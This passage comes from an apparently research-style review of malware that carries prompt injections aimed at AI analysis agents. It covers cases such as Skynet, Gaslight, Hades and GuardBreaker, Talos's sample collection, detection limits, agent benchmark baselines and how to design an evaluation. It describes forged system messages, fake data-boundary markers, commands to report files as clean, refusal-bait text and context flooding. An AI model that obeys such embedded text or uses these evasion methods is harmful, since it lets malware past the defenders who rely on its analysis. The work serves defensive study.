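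Skynet's author wanted the model to abandon its task, take on a different one and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tried this on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the original analysis. This test alone is weak evidence, because two failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 84% (the upper limit of the exact 95% confidence interval). But Choi and colleagues tried the same kind of blunt command on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it failed on all 35 programs. Check Point Research thought the attempt was probably not close to working, and Hendrik de Bruin, a consultant at the company, told The Stack that it was far below the standard of state hackers.

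A more capable example appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a compiled Mac backdoor, written in Rust, that gives its operator an interactive shell and can collect browser data, command histories and the file that stores the user's passwords. SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research group, attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

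Gaslight contains 38 fabricated system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of injected text in total. They include security warnings and reports of expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. The attackers apparently wanted an agent to conclude that its session had broken down and to abort, shorten or refuse the analysis. They also imitated the markers that a host application might use to separate a program's text from the application's own messages. Marking text as data, the defence that Santos-Grueiro tested, helps less if the program's author can forge the end of the marked section.

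The decompiler's length limit would damage this text less than it would damage a complete decoy program. If Ghidra displayed the 38 messages as one string and cut it off after 2,048 characters, about 22 would remain, assuming the messages are of similar length. An agent that read those 22 might still believe that its session had failed, whereas half a fake program would probably look broken. However, the 38 messages do not amount to 38 independent attempts, because they form a single block that an agent would probably believe or dismiss as a whole.

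SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and does not report testing the injected messages on a model. None of the static scanners on VirusTotal detected the file when SentinelLABS published its analysis, but the messages are unlikely to be the reason, since they address language models and not conventional scanners. Other accounts present what the attackers intended as something the malware achieved. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the malware as causing AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis and thereby enabling data theft. The SentinelLABS report does not support either claim.

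In June 2026, the Hades campaign spread through malicious versions of Python packages, many of them for bioinformatics. SC Media reports that it ran a JavaScript program that stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines and the systems that build their software. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes later packages that used compiled components to start the JavaScript. The prompt injection was in the script, ahead of the malicious code, so Hades is mainly evidence about scripts even though part of the delivery was compiled.

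The text in Hades served more than one purpose. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), Socket found fabricated system instructions and material likely to violate a model's usage policies, which could make the model refuse the analysis. StepSecurity found text in the same campaign that instructed the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. Zscaler's comparison of three waves of related attacks lists prompt injection only for Hades, so these attackers seem to have added it to a method that already worked.

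No published success rate for the Hades text is known. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the company quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of their publication. The text therefore did not stop Endor Labs' system from catching those packages, but this does not show that a language model resisted it. Endor Labs mentions a warning sign unrelated to the text, namely that the attackers had uploaded Python packages with a JavaScript tool.

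In August 2026, the Slovak security company ESET reported a technique it calls GuardBreaker. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used a script containing it early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script, written in the Windows scripting language VBScript, downloads and installs a loader, a program that brings in further malware. A comment in the script contains a request for help with building a nuclear weapon, apparently meant to make a model refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code.

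GuardBreaker contains no false claims about the program or instructions about the analysis, so a filter that looks for either could miss it. A refusal would help the attackers most if the surrounding system lets through any file the model doesn't flag. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) quotes ESET's head of AI recommending that companies back up AI analysis with sandboxes, behavioural analysis and human experts. ESET describes the comment's purpose but doesn't report how often models refused.

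| Malware | Form | What the text was meant to achieve | Known result on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | PowerShell script | No analysis, or a false description | No separate result |
| Skynet | Unfinished compiled program | A report of no malware | Failed on both models tried |
| Gaslight | Working compiled backdoor | An aborted, shortened or refused analysis | None |
| Hades | JavaScript in Python packages | A refusal, or a report that the package is clean | None |
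| GuardBreaker | VBScript | A refusal | None |

Only two of the five examples, Gaslight and Skynet, are compiled programs. Attackers put injected text in Gaslight, a finished, working backdoor far more complex than the two-function test programs, but the result is not known. Skynet is unfinished, and its injection attack failed.

None of the five includes a complete fake decompilation like the one Crawford and colleagues used. Real attackers have relied on short claims, commands and attempts to make the AI refuse, which don't have to match the structure of the host program. This fits the prediction that a complete false account becomes harder to build as programs grow, but attackers may simply have chosen the easiest method.

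One other case relies on length. ESET describes a JavaScript package whose main file repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window so that the malicious code would fall outside it. This would make a small program as hard for the model to read as the largest scripts in Cloudflare's experiment, without persuading the model of anything.

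### Eighty-four samples from Talos

Fetterman's collection is the largest published set of such malware. It contains 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, in four families that Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Samples in the same family are related programs, so the 84 samples do not represent 84 separate decisions to try prompt injection. Other companies may also have described some of the same malware under different names.

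The spread of the FRUITSHELL comment gives a better idea of how attackers adopt the technique. In the 15 months after someone first submitted the script to VirusTotal, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts. These came from at least four attackers and ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection, and none was a version of FRUITSHELL. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text, possibly the same comment, to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks, and found it in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use.

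Fetterman infers from such text that attackers expect to encounter AI tools. That is plausible, but the fact that attackers copy the text is weak evidence that they have seen it work. A comment takes almost no effort to add, and an attacker whose script gets past a company's defences usually can't tell whether a model misclassified it or no model analysed it. An ineffective comment could therefore keep spreading for a long time.

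Talos also tested the techniques, and the best one changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman calls their effect inconsistent. His summary does not give the models, the analyst's prompts, the samples or the number of runs, so the 35% figure cannot be used to estimate the success rate for compiled programs, let alone large ones.

When researchers test several techniques and report the best one's success rate, chance tends to inflate that rate. Suppose researchers run ten techniques 20 times each, and every technique has a true success rate of 20%. There is a 60% chance that at least one technique will succeed in seven or more runs, a measured rate of 35% or higher. Running each technique more times would reduce this inflation, as would retesting only the leading techniques.

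It is also unclear whether an outcome in the attacker's favour means a refusal, a milder verdict or a detailed false report. Some of these outcomes might have occurred even without the injected text, as some false claims did on the clean builds in RARE-Bench.

Even if correct, a figure of 35% could mean that the text works every time on about a third of the files, or about a third of the time on every file. In the first case, repeating the analysis would not help. In the second, a company could run each analysis three times and investigate the file if any run raised an alarm. If the runs were independent, the attack would get past all three only about 4% of the time (0.35³). According to the notes for *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, a Beers with Talos podcast episode with Fetterman, it takes considerably more investigation to establish whether AI features in malware work.

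### Selection in the known cases

These reports include only cases that somebody found. If injected text leads an automated system to clear a file, and nothing else flags it, no researcher has a reason to examine it. Successful attacks are therefore less likely than failed ones to appear in any collection.

In an invented example, attackers release 1,000 files with injected text, which misleads the AI system in 600 cases and fails in 400. Investigators later find 5% of the files that the system cleared and 80% of those that it flagged, so they know of 30 successful attacks and 320 failed ones. The success rate among these known files is about 9%, although the true rate is 60%. Known cases can therefore be a poor guide to the true rate unless the chances of discovery are also known.

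The bias disappears if investigators find both groups equally often, which is possible when they do not rely on language models. SentinelLABS found Gaslight through an update to XProtect, the malware protection built into Apple computers. Apple's rule identified the exact file without depending on any text inside it, so this method could have found Gaslight even if a language model had failed to detect it. But finding a file this way does not show whether a company's AI system had cleared it earlier.

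The injected text can also draw attention to a file. The Stack reports that Check Point Research would have treated Skynet as just another experiment without the injected string. Early examples of a new technique attract attention whether or not they work, so the published cases may include many crude attempts that researchers would otherwise have ignored.

The Talos collection has a more specific bias because of how the group finds its samples. According to *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), the group's tool searches data that others have already extracted from the files, including strings, sandbox behaviour and antivirus labels, and does not download or run the malware. One of the tool's filters looks for text explicitly addressed to AI systems.

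Such a filter is well suited to finding FRUITSHELL, whose comment names its intended readers. It is less likely to find a false but ordinary-looking description of a program's purpose, which need not mention AI or give any instruction. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, such descriptions misled Gemini 2.5 Pro far more often than commands did, so the collection may underrepresent the more effective kind of attack. The collection may also miss text that becomes readable only after unpacking, unless it appears in a sandbox record.

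The number of known cases could rise even if the share of malware with injected text stayed constant, because Talos began looking for this text deliberately and other companies now have reason to do the same. A company that keeps its old files could get closer to the real number by searching for injected text in those its AI system had cleared. It would then need to rerun the analysis without that text, because the system might have missed the malicious code anyway.

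### Whether readable text is always detectable

Fetterman argues that injected text must always be plain text and is "therefore always detectable". This is partly right, because a model can only respond to text that reaches it in a form it can interpret. But text that is readable when it reaches the model may not be readable in the original file, so a scanner has to check the same text the model receives. If it checks only a packed file, it can miss an injection that an agent reads after unpacking the program.

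The Talos samples cannot test the claim because they were found by searching for recognisable text, so they include only text that the search could recognise. Data on missed text have to come from experiments in which researchers plant the text themselves. In the follow-up experiment on small compiled programs, the detector flagged every list of strings but missed more than a third of the decompiled functions, and an adaptive attack often got past its check of the decompiled code.

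These results support a weaker version of the claim. Injected text does leave evidence, and a list of strings seems to be a good place to look for it, but a detector can still miss injected text in its input. The adaptive attacks might also have been easier to detect in the string lists, where the detector did better.

The kind of copying that Fetterman found should be the easiest to detect. An exact search for the FRUITSHELL comment would catch all ten known scripts with almost no false alarms, because legitimate developers have no reason to include it. But attackers can evade an exact search by changing the wording, and a broader search would also match harmless text, such as the instructions in some legitimate programs that use a language model.

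Readable sentences in a program may become a weaker sign of an attack if AI-written code makes them more common in ordinary software. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security describes well-written, uniformly structured log messages in decompiled code, which she treats as a possible sign that the code was generated by AI.

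Fetterman's main advice to companies is to build their tools so that text inside a sample counts as evidence and never as an instruction, an approach that does not depend on perfect detection. This would address the commands in Skynet and some of the text in Hades, but not a false account that the model accepts as evidence. GuardBreaker might still work, because a model could refuse to continue after reading about nuclear weapons even if it correctly identified the request as part of the file. SentinelLABS goes further and advises developers to be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely, which is difficult with compiled programs because analysts need the strings.

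## How analysis agents perform on harder programs without an attack

Agents also misread programs that contain no injected text, as Cloudflare's models did with most of the largest scripts. To measure how well an attack works on large binaries, researchers therefore need to know how often the agent analyses similar binaries correctly without an attack.

If an attack aims to make the agent describe a program falsely, the right baseline is the share of clean programs that the agent describes correctly. If it aims to stop the analysis, the right baseline is the share of clean programs that the agent finishes analyzing.

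Evaluations published since August 2025 provide parts of both baselines. They use puzzles, small programs built from source, and real malware, but none varies program size while keeping everything else the same.

### Puzzles with checkable answers

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a program. The answer is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge a written report. Benkraouda and colleagues gave nine models 88 such challenges. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and 61 from NYU-CTF, a harder collection. The agents could use disassemblers, decompilers, debuggers and scripting tools, and got one attempt at each challenge.

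With the standard prompt, solve rates ranged from 45% for Codex, a coding model in the GPT-5 family, to 62% for Claude Opus 4.7. Solve rates varied more with difficulty than with the choice of model. Opus 4.7 solved 93% of the picoCTF challenges but 48% of the harder NYU-CTF challenges.

Part of the picoCTF score may come from memory. Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the 27 picoCTF flags (7.4%) exactly when given only the challenge descriptions. No model reproduced an NYU-CTF flag exactly. Renaming the NYU-CTF challenges that a model had already solved lowered its solve rate on them by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that drop is probably ordinary variation, since the models had solved each challenge only once and might have failed some on a second attempt even without the renaming.

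In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) tested models on crackmes, which are small practice programs that accept only the right password, file or serial number. They generated 12 from their own templates and took eight from public sites. Each model had five minutes and three submissions per program.

| Programs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier generated programs | 6 solved | 5 solved | 4 solved |
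| Six harder generated programs | 5 solved | 2 solved | 1 solved |
| Eight public programs | 3 solved | 2 solved | 1 solved |

No model succeeded on a second or third submission after failing on its first. Without the five-minute limit, the models would probably have found more solutions, but perhaps not many more. In the tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, which had more generous limits, agents found 85% of their solutions within five minutes.

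### Size, language and obfuscation

Binary size is a poor guide to difficulty. Six of the generated crackmes are 14,416 bytes long, because fixed overhead takes up most of the file. Claude Opus 4.7 solved four of them and ran out of time on the other two. The four it solved have 17 to 39 lines of source code and the two it didn't have 41 and 45, so source length hardly explains the difference. One of the unsolved programs scatters its checks among misleading branches, and the other combines a running checksum with table lookups.

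Three of the generated programs come closer to testing the effect of size. All three check a serial number against a user name and have 28 to 37 lines of source, but one is in C, one in Rust and one in Go. The C binary is 14 kilobytes, while the Rust and Go binaries are 383 kilobytes and 1.2 megabytes because their compilers add supporting code. GPT-5.5 solved the C and Go versions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved only the C version, and Kimi K2 solved neither the Rust nor the Go version. The added library code seems to make the task harder, but no model solved the Rust version, which is less than a third the size of the Go version. With one run per model, these results can only suggest a pattern.

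Choi tested the effect of volume more directly, though not with larger programs. He added a large amount of unrelated material to the evidence extracted from 182 Windows and Linux files and asked three models for verdicts. The share of malicious files that raised an alert did not clearly change (up 3.0 points, 95% interval −1.2 to 7.4), but the share of harmless files the models labelled benign fell by 5.5 to 11.0 points. If large programs have the same effect, false alarms may increase before missed malware does.

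Compiler optimisation could also affect how well agents perform, because rearranging code to make it faster can leave the decompiled version looking less like the source. None of the published scores here isolates this effect. David and Gervais compiled their C programs with optimisation switched on. Efe and Raina (2026) used one optimisation level for all of their programs in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*.

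Obfuscation has clearer effects, but Radey and colleagues found that many studies of binary code leave out obfuscated programs because models struggle with them. Typical scores therefore probably overstate how well agents would do on malware. In CrackMeBench, two of the three models failed on the program with misleading branches. Choi found a smaller effect after removing indicators such as web addresses from the extracted evidence, which is roughly what an analyst would see if the malware encrypted them. When the models gave verdicts directly, the share of malicious files on which they raised alerts fell by 10.0 percentage points.

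One crackme imitates packing by keeping its password-check data encrypted until the program runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both solved it. However, its code stays readable, and the agents could run the program and watch it decrypt the data, so their success is little evidence that they could analyze a fully packed program statically.

### How runs fail

Benkraouda and colleagues recorded why 852 unsuccessful runs ended. Agents exhausted their budget in half of them, gave up in 25%, and reached the limit on planning rounds in 19%. Tool errors ended 4%, and the remaining 2% were stopped from outside or timed out.

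The models failed in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, so it abandoned roughly half of all the challenges even without an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exhausted its budget in 95% of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the most trouble with errors, which ended 37% of its failed runs. An experiment that tested analysis-stopping attacks on Codex and counted every abandoned run as a success would greatly overstate how well the attacks work.

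Agents seldom failed because they couldn't get the code. On NYU-CTF, they disassembled or decompiled the program in 82% of failed runs, compared with 64% of successful ones. They recognised the central algorithm in 46% of failed runs, compared with 76% of successful ones, and worked out what a valid input must satisfy in 19%, compared with 49%. In failed runs, agents also repeated more commands and made more passes over the whole program.

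When the budget was raised from $3 to $5 per challenge, Opus 4.7 succeeded in about four (14%) of the 28 runs that had failed after using up the smaller budget. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the limit is competence rather than resources. Their evidence supports this, and the extra money may have helped even less than the 14% suggests, because some of those four runs could have succeeded on a second attempt at $3. They expect newer models to exceed the solve rates they measured but think comprehension will remain the bottleneck.

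Some agents in CrackMeBench found the code that checks the password but kept exploring until their time ran out. Others stopped too early, with a script that produced the right serial number only for the one user name they had seen. David and Gervais caught this error by testing each script on hidden user names. A written explanation could have sounded convincing even if it got the algorithm wrong.

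Neither puzzle benchmark reports which functions the agents opened, so there is no measured rate of missed functions. Choi's system can miss functions because its optional decompiler stage selects them only up to a fixed limit, taking those with developer-given names first and then the largest. In a large stripped program, it might leave out a short routine that deletes backups. Choi used this stage on only 20 hand-picked files, too few to estimate how often that happens.

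Input size caused a different failure in Choi's main experiment. For 11 malicious files, none of the six models returned a usable answer, because the extracted evidence ranged from 2.9 to 25.2 megabytes. The system limited the number of strings but not their length. Choi's detection rates count these files as missed, although no model classified them.

Agents face further problems when they run the program. Radey and colleagues note that some malware uses strict time limits to prevent observation, and a model can exceed them while it reasons. The analyst may then draw conclusions from a program that has stopped behaving normally. Agents also depend on emulation, which works poorly for many devices other than ordinary computers.

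### Tests on real malware

Malware tests usually measure only whether an agent correctly labels a program malicious or benign, which it can do without understanding the program. The error rates in these tests still show how much malware an attack could hide by getting the agent to label it benign.

Chawla and Prasad gave decompiled Windows programs to several models. On files from 2017, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 26% of the malware and flagged 14% of the harmless programs as malware. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also missed about 26% but flagged 47% of the harmless programs, and Llama 3.3 70B missed 15% and flagged 79%. These comparisons are rough because programs that exceeded a model's input limit were excluded, so each model received a different set.

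Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 41% of the malware from 2025. Further training on 200 of the smallest older files reduced this to 16%, but false alarms rose from four to six of the 28 harmless programs. With only 28 harmless programs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the original false-alarm rate runs from 4% to 33%.

By Chawla and Prasad's published counts, XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning classifier, was more accurate than the retrained model on the 2025 files. It correctly detected 106 files and correctly cleared 24, which is 130 of 148, or 88%. The retrained model reached 83%. Chawla and Prasad, however, give XGBoost's accuracy as 74% and report that the retrained model was more accurate.

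Efe and Raina compiled 50 harmless and 50 malicious C programs and decompiled each with Ghidra and with RetDec, another free decompiler. They scored five smaller models by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. With Ghidra alone, scores ranged from 71.8 for GPT-5.4-mini to 88.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most errors were missed malware. GPT-5.4-mini's score implies that it missed at most about 44% of the malicious programs, and it missed that many only if it raised no false alarms.

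Four of the five models scored 3.6 to 13.9 points higher with both decompilers' versions than with their better single version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Efe and Raina tested for comparison, scored lower with both (85.4) than with RetDec alone (90.3). The gains are not evidence that a second decompiler protects against planted text, which would appear in both versions.

Choi's collection of 1,195 Windows and Linux binaries is larger, but the models in his main experiment were given metadata, imports and strings, not decompiled code. If suspicious and malicious verdicts both count as alerts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 0.7% of the Windows malware and flagged 18.5% of the harmless Windows programs, while Gemma4-31B missed 23.3% and flagged 1.7%. Because Gemini detected more malware, an attack meant to produce a benign verdict could change more of its correct verdicts, but its detections may partly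 reflect a tendency to flag any program.

The accidental clues in Choi's collection make even the good scores hard to interpret. A simple classifier using processor type, file size, randomness of the data, packing and signature reached 93.6% balanced accuracy on the Windows files, slightly above the models' average of 92.4% for direct verdicts.

Microsoft tested its Project Ire agent on Windows drivers and then on a harder set of files. On the drivers, it detected 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, according to Microsoft. TheISO-style second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems could not classify and experts had not reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*. In that test, 89% of the files it flagged were malicious, but it detected only 26% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones (SiliconANGLE,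 2025). These figures imply that about 2,200 of the files were malicious and that Project Ire missed roughly 1,600 of them.

In this test, nearly nine in ten of the files the system flagged were malicious, but it flagged only about a quarter of the malware. The Hacker News (2025) mistakenly reported the first figure, which is the precision, as the share of malicious files the system classified correctly.

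| Test | Malware missed | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chawla and Prasad, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2017 files | 26% | 14% |
| Same model, 2025 files | 41% | 14% |
| Retrained model, 2025 files | 16% | 21% |
| Choi, six models, Windows files | 0.7–23% | 0.3–19% |
| Same models, Linux files | 5–41% | 0–3% |
| Project Ire, Windows drivers | 17% | 2% |
| Project Ire, files that other systems could not classify | 74% | 4% |

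At the launch, Microsoft planned to use the prototype in its Defender security products under the name Binary Analyzer, The Hacker News reported. In August 2026, a year later, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still cited the precision and recall from the driver test. The drop in recall from 0.83 to 0.26 is the clearest sign of how far a baseline can fall when the same system moves to harder files. The files in the harder test were chosen for their difficulty and were not necessarily large.

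### How many clean programs an attack test needs

Researchers need about 96 programs to measure an attack's success rate to within ten percentage points either way with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10²). This assumes a rate near 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. For a false-description attack, these should be programs that the agent analyses correctly without injected text.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.3% of the NYU-CTF challenges. At that rate, the researchers would need about 199 clean programs to expect 96 correct analyses (96 / 0.483), and about 225 to have a 95% chance of reaching 96. The 61 challenges in the NYU-CTF set would yield only about 29 correct analyses, which would increase the margin of error from 10 to 18 points.

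At Project Ire's recall of 0.26 on the hardest files, the expected number of malicious programs needed rises to about 370. The programs that remain will be the easier ones, so the result will apply to attacks on programs that the agent can handle, not to attacks on all programs of that size.

A single correct analysis is also weak evidence that the agent would get the program right again. When Choi repeated direct verdicts on the same malware evidence, the alert decision stayed the same in 98.0% of cases and the exact label in 91.8%. At those rates, about two alert decisions and eight labels would change across 96 programs without an attack.

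The baseline also depends on the prompt as well as the model. Efe and Raina raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with Ghidra from 75.0 to 88.9 by adding a list of suspicious behaviours to the instructions. A clean score measured with one prompt therefore cannot serve as the baseline for an attack measured with another.

### Programs that could carry injected text

Of these evaluations, only Choi's included text meant to mislead the model, and he left the binaries unchanged. Besides the instruction-like text described earlier, he tested harmless-looking material. For direct verdicts, this material lowered the share of malware that raised an alert by 4.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 8.1). Benkraouda and colleagues changed the names and descriptions of challenges, but only to test for memorisation.

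The generated crackmes would be the easiest programs to adapt for testing injections. David and Gervais released the generator and the source code, so researchers could build clean, control and injected versions of each program and still check automatically whether the agent had understood it. But none has more than 54 lines of source, and the benchmark excludes malware. Using the Rust and Go versions would add library code but little behaviour that an injection could make the agent misdescribe.

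Efe and Raina's malicious programs range from 20 to 2,030 lines of source, with a median of 261, and all but one come from real malware families, so they are the best candidates here for malicious hosts of different sizes. They would need work first, because Efe and Raina compiled them as object files, which cannot run until a linker joins them to the rest of a program. The researchers also kept some symbol names, left out packing and obfuscation, and never ran the malware.

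The real malware in the other collections comes as compiled binaries without source code. Researchers can alter such files, as Choi and colleagues did in *ALIBI*, but it is harder to build a matched control and to confirm that the program still behaves as before. The 300 harmless Linux programs in Choi's collection are more promising because they come from packages of Debian, a Linux distribution that publishes its source code. Researchers could rebuild these realistic programs with injected text and test the effect of size separately from that of malice.

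## What an evaluation of broad applicability would need

Rebuilding Debian packages would show how size affects an attack on harmless software. A claim of broad applicability also covers real malware, other platforms, and models the attacker has never tried. An evaluation of these could take many of its rules from earlier work on malware experiments and attacks on machine-learning systems.

### Choosing the programs

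Researchers first need to define the population they want to draw conclusions about. This could be all compiled Windows and Linux malware that a security company received for the first time in the past year. Results from a representative sample would apply to that population, but not to scripts, phone apps or malware from five years ago.

A random draw from the company's incoming files would be a poor sample. In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues examined 44,958 files that a public analysis service had received in one month. According to labels from the antivirus company Kaspersky, almost 80% of the files belonged to 10% of the malware families. At least 3% of the files, and possibly as many as 33%, were legitimate software. The researchers therefore advise balancing samples by family and removing legitimate software from malware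 sets.

Related files add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose 96 files come from 12 families, eight from each, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The sample gives as much information as 96 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 31, independent files. Taking one file per family avoids this loss, but 96 families are hard to find. The median paper in the survey by Rossow and colleagues used eight families, and Choi's collection has 28 family labels. Choi sorted his 1,195 binaries into 1,001 clusters of near-duplicates and treated each cluster as one unit when he calculated confidence intervals. This corrects for near-duplicates, but related files that look different can still end up in separate clusters.

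Harmless programs must be chosen with equal care, as an experiment in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* shows. DREBIN, an Android malware detector, detected 96.4% of malicious apps when they came from Chinese app stores and the harmless apps came from Google Play, but only 84.6% when both came from Google Play. Google Play's web address was one of the five features that best identified harmless apps, so the detector had partly learned to recognize where an app came from. Compiled programs can contain similar clues. In Choi's collection, malware made up 88.3% of the 32-bit Windows programs but 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. Researchers should match malicious and harmless programs on processor type, packing and digital signature, or at least report results separately for each type.

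The age of the programs can also bias an evaluation. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue that near-perfect scores for Android malware detectors were often inflated because some experiments used an unrealistic mix of harmless and malicious apps, and others trained detectors on apps newer than those in the test. An extended version (2024) adds that even a repeatedly retrained detector may not perform consistently over time.

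For a language model, the equivalent mistake is to test it on malware that its training data already describes. The model might recognise a file from a published analysis and reject the false account for that reason alone. Developers do not always disclose when a model's training data ends, so the safest choice is malware that first appeared after the release of the newest model in the test. Repeating the evaluation every few months with new files would show whether the results still hold.

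Testing equal numbers of small and large programs makes comparison easier but distorts the overall success rate. Suppose four size bands contain 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the population, and the attack succeeds on 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the programs in them. Equal samples from each band would give an average of 32.5%, but the rate for the whole population is about 52%, because most of the programs are small. Researchers should report the rate for each band and weight the bands by their share of the population when combining them.

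### Varying one property at a time

The number of functions in a program is a better measure than its file size of how much an agent has to read. Researchers could group programs into four bands: up to 10 functions, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. They should also record the length of each program's decompiled text and the number of functions that reveal what the program really does.

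These quantities usually rise together in real software, but researchers with the source code can vary them separately. Copying library code into the binary adds functions and text without changing what the program does. Splitting long functions into short ones adds functions but keeps the amount of code about the same. Adding features gives the program more behaviour that a false account of it would have to cover.

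Such changes would help explain any effect of size. If only new features weaken the attack, the likely reason is that the code contradicts the false account. If library code alone changes the success rate, the cause is more likely to be how the agent searches and summarises the program.

Obfuscation is easier to isolate, because researchers can build the same source with and without it. Malice is the hardest property to vary on its own. Researchers could pair each malicious program with a twin that has the same structure but a harmless action. For example, if the original deletes the user's backups, the twin could delete temporary files it created itself. Researchers could then test whether an agent is harder to deceive when the hidden behaviour is harmful. Santos-Grueiro's benchmark already uses inert stand-ins for security-related behaviour.

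One sample can serve several of these comparisons. If half of 384 programs are malicious, the difference between the malicious and harmless halves has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The margin is the same for comparing obfuscated and unobfuscated programs if half of each group is obfuscated. But only 24 programs would be large, obfuscated and malicious, and a success rate from 24 programs has a margin of about 20 points. That combination is closest to the open question, so it should make up a larger share of the sample.

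### Matched builds and malware without source code

Each program needs a clean build, a control build and an injected build, as in RARE-Bench. Matching the control text to the injected text in length, position and appearance may not be enough. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the control matched the number and structure of the planted records, but its text did not name the false claim as directly, so he left it out of his main comparison.

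Researchers could separate the effect of the official-looking style from the effect of the false content by adding a build that contains a true description of the program in the same style. Liu and Gao similarly compared false notes with true ones. If the true description also changes the agent's report, the agent is relying on the text's presentation.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four constraints that anyone testing an attack on real software should define in advance. The first is what the attacker can change. This matters here because an attacker with the source code has more freedom than one with only the binary. The other three require the modified program to keep its original behaviour, the program to look plausible to a person, and the changes to survive processing that involves no machine learning,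 such as a filter or the decompiler's limit on string length.

No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that both versions must pass. For prompt injection, these tests should run every function that contains added text. Judging whether an altered build looks plausible usually requires people, so evaluators could ask analysts to pick out the altered builds without telling them how many there are.

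Most malware comes without source code, and every substitute loses something.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with published or leaked source | Malicious behaviour and properly matched builds | A representative sample, since few families have available source |
| Inert copy of a malicious program | Similar structure and matched builds that are safe to run | The harmful behaviour and some of the original's complexity |
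| Altered malware binary | Most of the real program | Text placed as a compiler would place it, and an easy check of behaviour |
| Text added to the tool's output | The real program, unchanged | Evidence that the text would survive compilation and decompilation |

Adding text to the tool's output is the safest option because nobody has to create new malware. Choi used a version of this method when he inserted text into extracted evidence. Its main weakness is that the added text always reaches the model, while text compiled into a program might not. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by testing the same text both ways on programs that have source code. If the attack succeeds on 50% of these programs through the tool's output but on only 30% when the text is compiled into them, the success rates for malware without source code are probably too high as well.

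Before comparing malware with an altered copy, researchers should confirm that the original performs its malicious action, because two builds that do nothing will appear to behave alike. When Rossow and colleagues ran 10,670 malware files, only 39.7% showed any network activity. Some of the rest probably relied on servers that were no longer available, and others may have needed a different environment.

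### Recording where an attack succeeds or fails

A single success rate does not show where in the process an attack fails. The following table uses invented figures to sort 100 runs on malicious programs into five outcomes.

| Outcome | Evidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The text reached the model | The whole text appears in the agent's log | 80 |
| The text influenced the model | The analysis moves towards the false account, compared with control runs | 45 |
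| The report was wrong | It says the program does what the attacker claimed | 30 |
| The verdict was wrong | It calls the malicious program harmless | 18 |
| The whole pipeline failed | No other tool or person caught the program | 4 |

In this example, the attack produced a false report in 30% of all runs, and in 37.5% of the runs in which the text reached the model. The organisation missed the malware in only 4% of runs. Reporting only one of these figures could make the attack look serious or almost harmless, depending on which one was chosen.

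The second outcome is the hardest to measure because reports vary even without an attack. Researchers can't tell from a single run whether the injected text changed the agent's reasoning, so they have to estimate its influence by comparing injected runs with control runs. The last two outcomes require a malicious host program, because a test with a harmless one can show that an agent wrote a false report but not that an infection got through.

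Measuring the final outcome also requires a realistic set of other defences. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns against relying on laboratory tests alone, a problem at least partly present in more than half of the 30 papers it reviews. A company could run the agent alongside its existing signatures, sandbox and analysts without letting the agent's verdicts affect any decision. The company would then know which of the agent's mistakes its other defences would have caught.

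An evaluation would need to count refusals, early stops, exhausted budgets, tool crashes and unreadable answers separately. When Choi's system runs malware, it similarly records whether the program failed, the time ran out or the monitoring tool was unavailable. In a false-description attack, a refusal counts as neither a successful attack nor a correct analysis. For an analysis-stopping attack, the measure of success is how many more refusals and early stops occur with the injected text than with the control.

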